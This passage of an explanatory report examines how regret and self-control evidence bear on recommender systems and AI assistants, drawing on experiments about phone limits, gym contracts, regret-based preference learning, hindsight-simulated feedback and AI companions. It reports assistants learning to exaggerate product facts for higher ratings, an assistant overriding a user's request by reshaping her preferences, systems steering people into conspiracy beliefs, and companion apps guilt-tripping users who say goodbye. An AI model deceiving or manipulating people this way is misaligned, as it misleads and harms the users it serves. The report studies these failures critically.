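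3. An extra minute a day in one three-week period adds about a third of a minute a day in the next, and those added minutes strengthen the habit in turn. In the long run, this roughly doubles the effect of temptation, from 24 minutes a day to 48, which is 31% of 153.

Half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from the model of habit, not from how people used their limits. The model also predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as habits weaken, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation. Most of their alternative assumptions give a figure higher than 31%. However, the participants were not representative of American adults, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal. The calculation also assumes that the view people take in advance is the right one, which someone who trusts the midnight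 choice would deny.

People differ widely around this average. In a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The treatments improved people's later reports about their phone use and well-being two to three times as much among those who had expressed more interest in cutting down at the start. This is some support for taking complaints seriously, though it compares one set of self-reports with another.

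People can also value something highly while using it too much. According to the brief, American social media users lose about $20 billion a year from overuse, but estimates cited there suggest that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to them. The benefits of cutting down were small. The bonus raised a measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. In a 2025 experiment described in the brief, an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram raised a similar measure by about 0.05. If the late-night reader is like these participants, they may want to read a little less but keep the phone.

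### When asking for a limit means something else

People may also accept a commitment device without wanting to be restrained. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered people either $80 with no conditions or $80 only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so taking it seems to show that a person wants the pressure. It was taken by 64% of people when the target was eight visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

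Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than eight, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, although few people need help to go less often. A later version of *Who Chooses Commitment?* reports that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Checks suggested that they had not simply confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. Carrera and colleagues think that people misjudge the value of unfamiliar offers and may feel some pressure to accept them.

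A different measure showed that the gym members did have self-control problems. Someone who expects to make eight visits should value being paid an extra $1 per visit at $8. If they would give up $10 for it, the other $2 must be for the push to go. By this measure, people valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00. But those who valued the push most were no more likely to take the contracts.

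Some members were also told how often they had been to the gym in the past, and that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made them value the push more but less likely to take the contracts, presumably because they now expected that they might miss the target and lose the $80. A request for a strict commitment can therefore be a sign of overconfidence. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left the people who took them worse off by an average of about $8 to $19, depending on the target.

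*When Commitment Fails* reports a similar problem with savings. Low-income bank customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55% defaulted and lost money. *When Commitment Fails* suggests that those who defaulted may have chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. They seem to have known that they needed restraint, but not how much they needed.

Allcott and colleagues reply that the gym results are less of a worry for their own experiment because their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for weeks, while the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. When Allcott and colleagues estimated self-control problems from how people valued the bonus, which is close to the method Carrera and colleagues prefer, the problems looked even larger. People who used the limits more also tended to report more addiction and a stronger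 wish to cut down. The reply is convincing about phone limits in general, but it also gives reason for some caution about any single request. The late-night reader who taps "lock at eleven" once may just be agreeing to a suggestion, but if they keep the lock for three months and would refuse an offer to keep them up later, they probably want the restraint.

### People who never ask

People who don't know they have a problem won't ask for help with it. In the phone experiment, participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though Allcott and colleagues had reminded them of their recent use just before they guessed. The gym members were further off. Carrera and colleagues estimated that they gave the later benefits of exercise only 55% of their full weight when deciding whether to go, but expected to give them 84%.

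People who know about their problem may still not look for a solution. Only 5% of the people who answered the first phone survey already used an app to limit their use, and Allcott and colleagues excluded them. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining people chose to restrict themselves when somebody showed them how, though none had reported doing so with an app before. This weakens the argument that someone who really regretted reading late would have moved the charger out of the bedroom, because people may not look for a restraint they would accept. Someone who reads late may never have thought of moving the charger, or may have tried an app that was too easy to override.

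Other people's behaviour can also make a limit unattractive. The 2026 brief describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues suggesting that some people would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it because everyone else does. A limit on one person's phone would cut that person off from their friends without changing what the friends do, so someone could sensibly refuse it and still regret how they spend their evenings. Allcott and colleagues add that adolescents may show little demand for limits because they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

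The strictness of a limit also matters, because one that nobody can relax may stop the late-night reader from checking a message about a sick parent, while one they can cancel with a tap may do nothing. The phone experiment varied its delays to study this trade-off, and Allcott and colleagues are analysing them with other researchers. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait could be enough. Someone who still wants the next chapter after the wait has given better evidence that they value it than someone who extends the limit at once.

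### Changing the choice or changing the rule

Commitment devices reveal what people expect to regret. We can also show people a past choice that conflicts with a standard they accept, and see which one they change. Leonard Savage changed his choice when he faced such a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people do the same in *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and six rules for choosing between lotteries. Under one rule, if you would pick lottery A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them, with real money at stake, or choose for themselves. On average, about 85% handed the choice over to each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered rules that they had reversed to make them unappealing. Under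 one of these, someone who picks A from all three lotteries must pick B from the pair. Only about 10% handed the choice over to the reversed rules, so participants were not just agreeing to any rule they saw.

Participants then chose between lotteries themselves and often broke the rules. Those who had adopted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not adopted it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

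Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

| What people did | Ordinary rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

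When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an ordinary rule, they usually kept the rule, so by their own account many of their original choices were mistakes. But more than a third of the conflicts went unresolved, and some people may have been deferring to the rule. In an online follow-up with 500 people, those with below-average scores on a reasoning test changed their choices to fit a rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule. Those with above-average scores changed their choices and dropped the rule about equally often.

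In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. People were clearly more willing to correct their choices for the ordinary version than for the reversed one in only two of the six cases. These were the rule about A, B and C, and transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Bayle and colleagues then tested the first of these rules on 451 new participants. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the ordinary rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one. The effect is real, but most violations stayed uncorrected. Of these participants, 78% adopted the ordinary rule and 51% adopted its opposite, so many must have adopted both.

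An endorsement may mean little if the person would also endorse the reverse. Violations that people leave uncorrected are harder to interpret. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken a complicated rule, even when somebody points it out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that people may instead see that they are breaking a rule and stand by their choice, in which case the theory behind the rule may be the wrong standard.

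The method carries over to late nights, but the percentages don't, because people aren't tempted by different lotteries at different times of day. An assistant could show the reader their eleven o'clock plan next to their record for the month, at a time when they aren't reading. If they move the plan to midnight, the plan was at least part of the mistake. If they keep it and ask for a lock, they are treating the late nights as the mistake. If they change nothing, the assistant shouldn't assume either.

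### Why more reading can mean less value

Most recommender systems, the programs that select what a platform shows each person next, learn from what people click on and how long they stay, not from asking them what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

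In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each item, the impulsive side automatically takes the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise the forward-looking side decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time it expects to lose to the impulsive side. After each item, the person still wants more with probability *q*, so on average they want 1/(1 − *q*) items and consume another *p*/(1 − *p*) after they have had enough.

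Suppose the late-night reader wants ten articles, each worth 1.5 to them. Further articles are worth nothing, and the time it takes to read any article would otherwise be worth 1. The platform can change what it offers in different ways.

| What the platform offers | Articles wanted | Unwanted extras | Total read | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with no automatic pull | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
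| More varied articles, still with no pull | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| The original mix with a strong pull (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| The original mix with a stronger pull (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The reader reads 14 articles in both the second and third versions, but gets seven times as much value from the second. A platform that counts only articles can't tell the two apart. If it keeps strengthening the pull, the total will rise to about 15, then drop to zero when the reader expects to be worse off for opening the app and stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. A model that infers preferences directly from behaviour would have classified these people as the most satisfied customers.

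The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from a mistaken inference rather than greed. But Kleinberg and colleagues have to assume that the forward-looking side's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks that people over-intellectualise their pleasures from a distance could reject that assumption, and with it the last column of the table, but would still have to explain why the reader deleted the app.

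The model also implies that whether people come back to an app may reveal more about what they value than how long they stay does, because opening an app is a forward-looking decision. This won't help much with the late-night reader if the phone is already in their hand when they get into bed.

### Recommending what people would like to choose

A platform could instead ask people what they would ideally choose. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested systems that made personal recommendations in real time to 6,488 people, based on either their actual preferences or their ideal ones. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to think their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more for the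 service.

People might have felt better off partly because they liked being shown something respectable, whether or not it was more valuable. Their willingness to pay is harder to dismiss, especially for someone who trusts choices as evidence of what people value. It also means that a platform that sells subscriptions might do better with fewer clicks, though one that sells advertising might not.

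*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) cautions against replacing behavioural data with what people say they prefer. People can often tell that they prefer one option without knowing why, so their explanations can mislead. The paper recommends adding stated preferences to the behavioural record, along with clues such as search queries, the emotional tone of content and how quickly people interact with it. If the late-night reader says they want serious history, searches for it at lunchtime and then races through celebrity news at midnight, a system can learn more from all three signals than from any one of them.

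Courts now have to consider how platforms hold people's attention. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. Thousands of similar suits are pending. Allcott and colleagues propose a distinction that could help decide them. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would reject it in advance, and merely engaging if they would still choose it in advance. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so usage data alone can't separate them. A platform could ask the late-night reader at noon whether the next chapter should open by itself that night. If they say no but keep the recommendations, they object to the automatic chapter rather than the novels.

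## What regret has shown about AI assistants

When a platform asks the late-night reader at noon about the next chapter, it gets a judgement made in advance. Researchers have also studied what people think of an AI assistant's help after they have lived with the results. These researchers use "regret" both for the feeling and in its machine-learning sense, which is how much worse a decision is than the best available one. The two can differ, because people can feel bad about the best available decision or feel fine about a much worse one.

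### Regret as a shortfall

Developers who train a system on people's comparisons of two short clips of behaviour usually assume that people prefer the clip in which more has gone well by the end. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. Under the usual assumption, people should prefer the first clip, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second, because the driver did the best thing possible.

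They propose that people compare how far each clip falls short of the best available decisions. For each step, they take two numbers. *V\** is what the situation is worth if the person acts as well as possible from then on. *Q\** is what it is worth if the person first does what they actually did and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a clip is the sum of *V\** − *Q\** over its steps, and:

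probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 = 1/(1 + e^−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1))

Suppose two clips of the late-night reader both end at two in the morning. In the first, they have read all evening, which has given them 8 points of pleasure and will leave them a next day worth 2. In the second, they have slept, which has given them 1 point so far and will leave them a next day worth 12. Under the usual assumption, people compare only the points so far, 8 and 1, and 99.9% of them would prefer the first clip. The regret formula also counts the next day. Reading then totals 10 and sleeping totals 13, which is the best available, so reading has a regret of 3 and sleeping has a regret of zero. The formula predicts that 95% of people will prefer the second clip.

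The two assumptions also differ on whether luck affects people's preferences. Suppose a safe option pays nothing, while a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who compares only results will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. If people compare results and never answer at random, a system can't learn whether to gamble from any number of their comparisons. Someone who compares decisions will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, whether the gamble was won or lost. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of decisions always identify the best behaviour.

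They tested the idea with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, earning money for reaching its destination and losing it for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The regret formula predicted these modestly better than the usual one, with an average error score of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual formula and 0.69 for guessing. These scores are roughly equivalent to giving people's actual answers a probability of 57%, 54% and 50% respectively.

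The van's moves had no random outcomes, so the experiment didn't test whether people can set luck aside, which Baron and Hershey's students failed to do. Knox and colleagues had also taught the participants what everything in the game was worth. Their formula starts from a person's values and calculates how far a decision falls short of them, so it still needs a normative assumption about what those values are.

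People can also learn to judge either way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained some people to follow one formula or the other, and showed others the totals that a formula uses. Both methods brought people's answers close to the chosen formula, although the game's rewards stayed the same. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects. So if people's comparisons fit the regret formula, part of the reason may be how the developer asked for them.

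Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, extend the approach to written answers. They argue that when people judge a half-finished piece of reasoning, they imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. A small language model trained on this assumption had a win rate of 37% on a standard test of helpfulness, compared with 24% for one trained with a common method without it. For a larger model, the figures were about 55% and 33%. A rival method based on how people weigh gains and losses did nearly as well on this test and better on another, so the results don't show that regret is the only good description of how people judge answers. The tests used AI systems to judge the answers and didn't ask users how they felt about them later.

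The feeling of regret and a shortfall from the best option can easily occur separately. The reader who gets an unforeseeable emergency call at six may bitterly regret a decision that had no shortfall. Ben, who persuaded himself that his novel would improve his reports, may have fallen well short of his best option and feel fine. A system that minimises the shortfall will therefore not necessarily leave people with fewer regrets, and a drop in regrets may not mean that the system has helped them decide better.

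### Why immediate ratings reward false optimism

The regret people feel has a more direct use in training. Users usually rate an assistant's advice as soon as they get it, when they can only predict how it will turn out, and their prediction depends partly on what the assistant has told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such early ratings give the assistant an incentive to make people too optimistic.

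Suppose a shopper needs a television with a particular feature. Buying one that has it is worth 1 to them, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The television on offer has a 20% chance of having the feature. If the assistant says so, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so they buy nothing and rate the advice 0. If the assistant exaggerates and the shopper believes the chance is 90%, they expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so they buy the television and rate the advice 0.8. Training on these ratings makes exaggeration more likely, though the purchase is still worth −0.6 on average.

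Liang and colleagues address this problem by having the shopper rate the advice after seeing what it led to. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to bad ones, so the researchers simulate them.

1. A language model plays a shopper, who asks the assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see all the products' features.
2. The shopper decides which product to buy, if any.
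3. Another model, which predicts what will happen in the world, works out the result, such as whether the television has the feature the shopper needed.
4. The shopper takes this into account and says which of two such conversations served them better. The developers train the assistant to have more conversations like the preferred one.

The third step removes the incentive to exaggerate because the assistant's words can change what the shopper buys but not what the product turns out to be. The simulation can therefore leave out the conversation. In the example, exaggerating now gets an average rating of −0.6, compared with 0 for honesty. The simulation will sometimes be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to cause them.

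In computer tests, a model trained on immediate ratings earned high ratings but served the shoppers' needs badly. On a scale from −1 to 1, simulated shoppers rated it 0.97, but the true value of their decisions averaged −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating fell to 0.41 and the true value rose to 0.18. The true value was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant itself supplied the simulated outcomes.

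Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a list of products and a requirement their purchase had to meet, such as an 8K screen. They could ask an assistant about the feature and the price before deciding. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 straight away. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

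| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. The difference appeared once people knew what they had bought. Returning a product is an action, so even an economist who distrusts complaints could accept this kind of regret as evidence.

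But this regret came from ignorance. The participants wanted a product that met their requirement and chose one that didn't because they lacked a fact. Bernheim and Rangel would call that a mistake without needing a theory of weakness of will. The late-night reader, by contrast, knows what time it is and what the morning will be like. A participant tempted by a television they thought they shouldn't buy would have been closer to akrasia, but the experiment had no such temptation, and the researchers chose the requirement for everyone.

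It isn't obvious how to extend the method to the late-night reader. A developer could simulate the next morning and have the reader rate the assistant then, but could equally simulate a relaxed Sunday or a day ten years later. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more accurate the further it extends. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count for 10% less with each step into the future, ignoring rewards after ten steps can distort a comparison by up to 3.1 points, and ignoring those after fifty by less than 0.05. But the proof assumes that what the person cares about never changes, and Keinan and Kivetz's participants regretted old indulgences less than recent ones. For late nights, a longer view might therefore change the answer without making it more accurate.

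People looking back also see only the option they took. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the shopper bought it. The dishwasher did what the shopper needed, and they didn't know about the cheaper one, so they had nothing to regret. Liang and colleagues score a decision by dividing the lowest suitable price by the price paid. This one scored 770/950, or about 0.81, while buying the cheaper model would have scored 1.

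### Regret in real conversations

Outside experiments, people are rarely asked for a second rating, but they sometimes come back and complain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such complaints to look for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, rather than reading them one by one themselves.

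Sharma and colleagues studied whether talking to the assistant left people less in charge of their lives. They count someone as disempowered in a situation if the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts out of line with their values. They define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, which is close to what this report calls endorsed values.

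A transcript doesn't usually show what those values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, such as the assistant confirming a delusion or a user asking it to make one personal decision after another. To find cases of actual harm, they looked for signs in what users said. For actions and value judgements, these included regret at having listened to the assistant and resentment at having ignored a gut feeling. In effect, they assumed that regret shows when an action went against a person's values.

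About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions, and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs. The researchers found no cases of inauthentic value judgements in this sample.

Many of the regretted actions were messages. Users asked the assistant what to write to a partner, a relative or an ex, sent its draft, and soon wished they hadn't. The summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The second sounds something like akrasia. If the user already thought sending the message was a bad idea, they acted against their better judgement, and the assistant made it easy. But the intuition may have been a faint unease that never became a judgement. In that case, the user is more like Stevens, who did what he thought best and learned from his regret that he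 cared about something else.

The regret may also be about how the message was received. According to the summaries, these messages often led to arguments, rejection or being blocked. Baron and Hershey's work suggests that a bad outcome alone would make people think less of the decision to send a message. If the ex had replied warmly, the same user might have felt that the assistant had chosen exactly the right words. So the regret in some of the 270 conversations probably reflects bad luck rather than a conflict with the user's values.

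Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because they could see only one conversation at a time. Someone who sends a message on Monday and regrets it on Thursday may never tell the assistant, or may mention it in a new conversation that doesn't show what the assistant originally wrote. Some people will also act against their values without noticing. The figures therefore give a rough idea of how often users express regret to the assistant, but are much less reliable for estimating how often users feel it.

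### What silence is worth

An assistant may take the absence of a complaint as approval. How strongly it should do this depends on how likely the person would be to complain if they regretted the result. Suppose 10% of people who send a message written by an assistant come to regret it, 5% of those say so in the same conversation, and nobody else expresses regret. Among the people who say nothing, the share who regret the message is (0.1 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9), or about 9.5%, which is only half a percentage point lower than the share among all senders.

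If the assistant asked everyone a few days later and 80% of those with regrets admitted them, a report of no regret would be much stronger evidence that the person had none. Among people who reported no regret, the share who had some would fall to (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. The percentages are invented, but the first case is probably closer to ordinary use, because most people who have sent an embarrassing message don't bother to tell the assistant that wrote it.

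A lack of expressed regret is even less informative when people hold false beliefs. Users who came to accept conspiracy theories or other distorted ideas in conversation with Claude sometimes acted on them, such as by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or became isolated. Yet most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret, as we should expect, because people can't regret a mistake until they recognize it. In the shopping experiment, participants regretted a bad purchase only because someone told them what they had bought, but nobody reliably corrects a person who wrongly thinks that their colleagues are spying on them.

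### What users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in different groups with the average for all rated conversations.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
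| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs of inauthentic value judgements | Well below average |
| Signs of actions out of line with the user's values | Well below average |

The signs that put a conversation into a group also affect its rating. Someone who tells the assistant that it made them do something stupid is likely to give it a thumbs down. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, regret often marked these actions and value judgements as harmful, which helps to explain the low ratings. We therefore can't conclude that ratings catch one kind of harm and miss another, or treat the low ratings as independent evidence that the actions went against anyone's values.

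The high ratings for false beliefs have a similar problem. The signs that a user had adopted a belief included thanking the assistant or saying it had opened their eyes, and grateful people tend to give a thumbs up. If a user realised a month later that the belief was false and was horrified, the rating would probably have come too early to show it.

The first row is more useful because a conversation could be potentially harmful whether or not the user later complained. It suggests that people often like being agreed with or told what to do at the time. The comparison is limited because people who give ratings may differ from those who don't, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some people may also want to hand over a decision and be right to do so.

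High ratings would matter most if developers trained assistants to seek them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic-style training uses to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a person's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to take over the person's judgement as answers picked at random. So the reward model lacked the strong preference for such answers that users' ratings seemed to show, but it also did little to protect people from advice they might regret.

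### Lowering regret without improving decisions

One response to these findings is to reward assistants when people report fewer regrets. Hindsight simulation shows that this can work when the assistant can't affect the outcome that people see. But the assistant can still affect how people feel about that outcome. In Liang and colleagues' method, the shopper's final rating depends on the conversation as well as the result. An assistant could truthfully say that a television lacks 8K resolution, then persuade the shopper that only snobs care about resolution. The shopper would buy the television, learn nothing surprising and be satisfied. This couldn't easily happen in the experiment, because the shopper's requirement was fixed, but people's requirements often aren't fixed in real life.

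*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request, and Alice ends up content with what Carroll and colleagues call "guilt-free unhealthy eating". She would then sincerely approve of what the assistant had done, though she might have been horrified by it when she made the request.

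Alice's guilt was evidence that she valued her health, and the assistant removed it. A developer who read her messages afterwards would see a satisfied customer with no guilt or regret. Unlike a shopper with the wrong television, she wouldn't change her mind on learning what she had eaten, because the assistant changed what she cares about.

Carroll and colleagues show with a simple calculation why a system might do this even if the person objects at first. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him some scores −100 by his present standards, but turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points each time he is shown more. After three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system scores each round by what Bob wants at the time, it does best to convert him whenever more than two rounds remain. The system only has to learn which actions lead to higher scores. It doesn't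 have to be malicious or even represent the idea of changing Bob's mind.

One remedy is to score everything by what the person wanted at the start, so that Alice's assistant would refuse the fast food and Bob would never see a conspiracy theory. But if Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, even if he might have come to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either leads to influence that people would object to or makes a system so cautious that in many situations it does nothing.

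They also point out that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome. The calculation would be the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with physiotherapy that someone hates at first and is later glad of. This is a new form of Harman's problem with later gladness. The deaf boy's parents will be glad of their choice because they come to love their son as he is, while Alice will be glad of hers because an assistant has talked her out of worrying. To call only the first change innocent, we have to look at how each happened and whether it involved deception or pressure, not only at how the person feels at the end.

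As Armstrong warned, the late-night reader's regret could fall because an assistant had persuaded them that five hours' sleep is plenty. They might also stop complaining because its replies were tedious. A count of regretful messages would fall in both cases, just as it would if the reader were sleeping more.

### Guilt when people try to leave

A system can also create guilt. AI companion apps let people chat with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

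The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between about 12% and 23% included a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the longest more than half included one. A farewell is useful evidence of what someone wants because it states an intention to stop. If the late-night reader types "goodnight" at eleven and is still chatting at midnight, they have at least changed their plan and may have broken a resolution.

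De Freitas and colleagues then had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations on six popular apps. After four exchanges, the model said goodbye, and in 37% of cases the app replied with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie that the user would miss, and some described the companion physically holding on to them. Because the users were simulated, the figure shows how the apps respond to a goodbye, not how real people feel when they get such a reply.

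De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion that used the same tactics. The most effective tactic made people up to 14 times as engaged after saying goodbye as they were without manipulation. People stayed because they were curious or because the message annoyed them and they wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Needy or coercive messages had the worst effects.

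A system that learned from time spent would count these extra minutes in the app's favour. An assistant that learned from guilt instead could also be wrong. If a user writes, "Sorry, I feel bad for leaving you," the assistant might infer that they feel bound by a standard, such as not abandoning a friend, when the app has just suggested that standard to them. We can infer from the guilt that the user is kind, or used to apologising, but very little about whether they want to spend the evening with the app. We also can't assume that guilt appeals work by making people feel guilty, since the experiments suggest that people stayed out of anger and curiosity.

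Suppose the late-night reader says goodnight to a companion app at eleven, gets a reply that sounds hurt and stays until one. At eleven they felt guilty about leaving, and at seven the next morning they regret having stayed. Both feelings are sincere, but they support opposite conclusions about what the reader values. The app produced the guilt and would earn money from it, whereas the reader regrets losing sleep they had already planned on when they said goodnight.

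## How an assistant could use these signals without paternalism

Suppose an assistant has disregarded the guilt that the companion app created and correctly concluded that the late-night reader would rather be asleep by midnight. It still has to decide what to do when the reader asks for the next chapter at five past twelve. Opening the chapter would help the reader do something they will probably regret, but refusing would be paternalism, which means interfering with or steering someone's choice for their own good without their agreement.

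An assistant can interfere with someone's late-night reading without being paternalistic. If it dims the screen because the light keeps the reader's partner awake, it is acting for the partner's good. If it locks the phone at eleven because the reader asked it to that afternoon, it has the reader's agreement. But if it secretly makes chapters load more slowly after eleven, it is steering the reader, who can't object without knowing about it.

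It also matters whose goal the assistant is pursuing. It might steer the reader towards a goal they already have, such as being alert at work, or towards one it has chosen for them, for example by recommending history because it rates romance novels as a waste of time. Most modern defenders of paternalism defend only the first. The two are hard to tell apart when the reader is still up with a novel at midnight. If they care about both novels and rest, deciding how much of one to give up for the other is part of setting their own goals, and an assistant that treats every late night as a failure makes that decision for them.

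### Who judges what is good for the reader

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a mild form of paternalism. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without forbidding any of them or making any much more expensive, and it should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". For example, a phone could fade to grey at eleven at night and return to colour with a tap. Charging five dollars for each chapter read after eleven would not be a nudge, because it would make reading much more expensive.

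This test is hard to apply to someone who judges the same night differently at midnight, at seven the next morning and ten years later. Sunstein addressed this difficulty in a 2018 article by separating several kinds of case. Some people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. Others recognise that they have a self-control problem, and a nudge helps them overcome it. But the test gives no single answer when people would be content with whatever they were nudged towards, or when the nudge shapes what they later prefer. A late-night reader who has asked for help has a recognised self-control problem. The test fails for Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about unhealthy food, because she judged herself better off once the assistant had changed her mind.

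Sunstein has since applied the idea to AI. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he suggests that AI systems could help people choose by supplying information they lack and correcting for their biases, including the tendency to make choices that leave their future selves worse off. He wants people to remain largely free to ignore the advice, because they care about different things. He also warns that self-interested companies could use such systems to exploit people's biases, and that the systems could themselves be biased.

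In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that nudges are too weak. She thinks people reliably choose bad means to their own ends, and that leaving them free to do so often does them more harm than stopping them would. She would ban cigarettes, for example. She says any such measure must serve the person's own long-term ends, work, and have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and that no more efficient measure may be available. Compulsory phone locks would be hard to justify on these conditions, because someone with a paperback by the bed can go on reading, and a voluntary lock would help many people with fewer drawbacks. Conly is also defending laws, which voters can repeal, whereas the late-night reader has no vote on an assistant's software.

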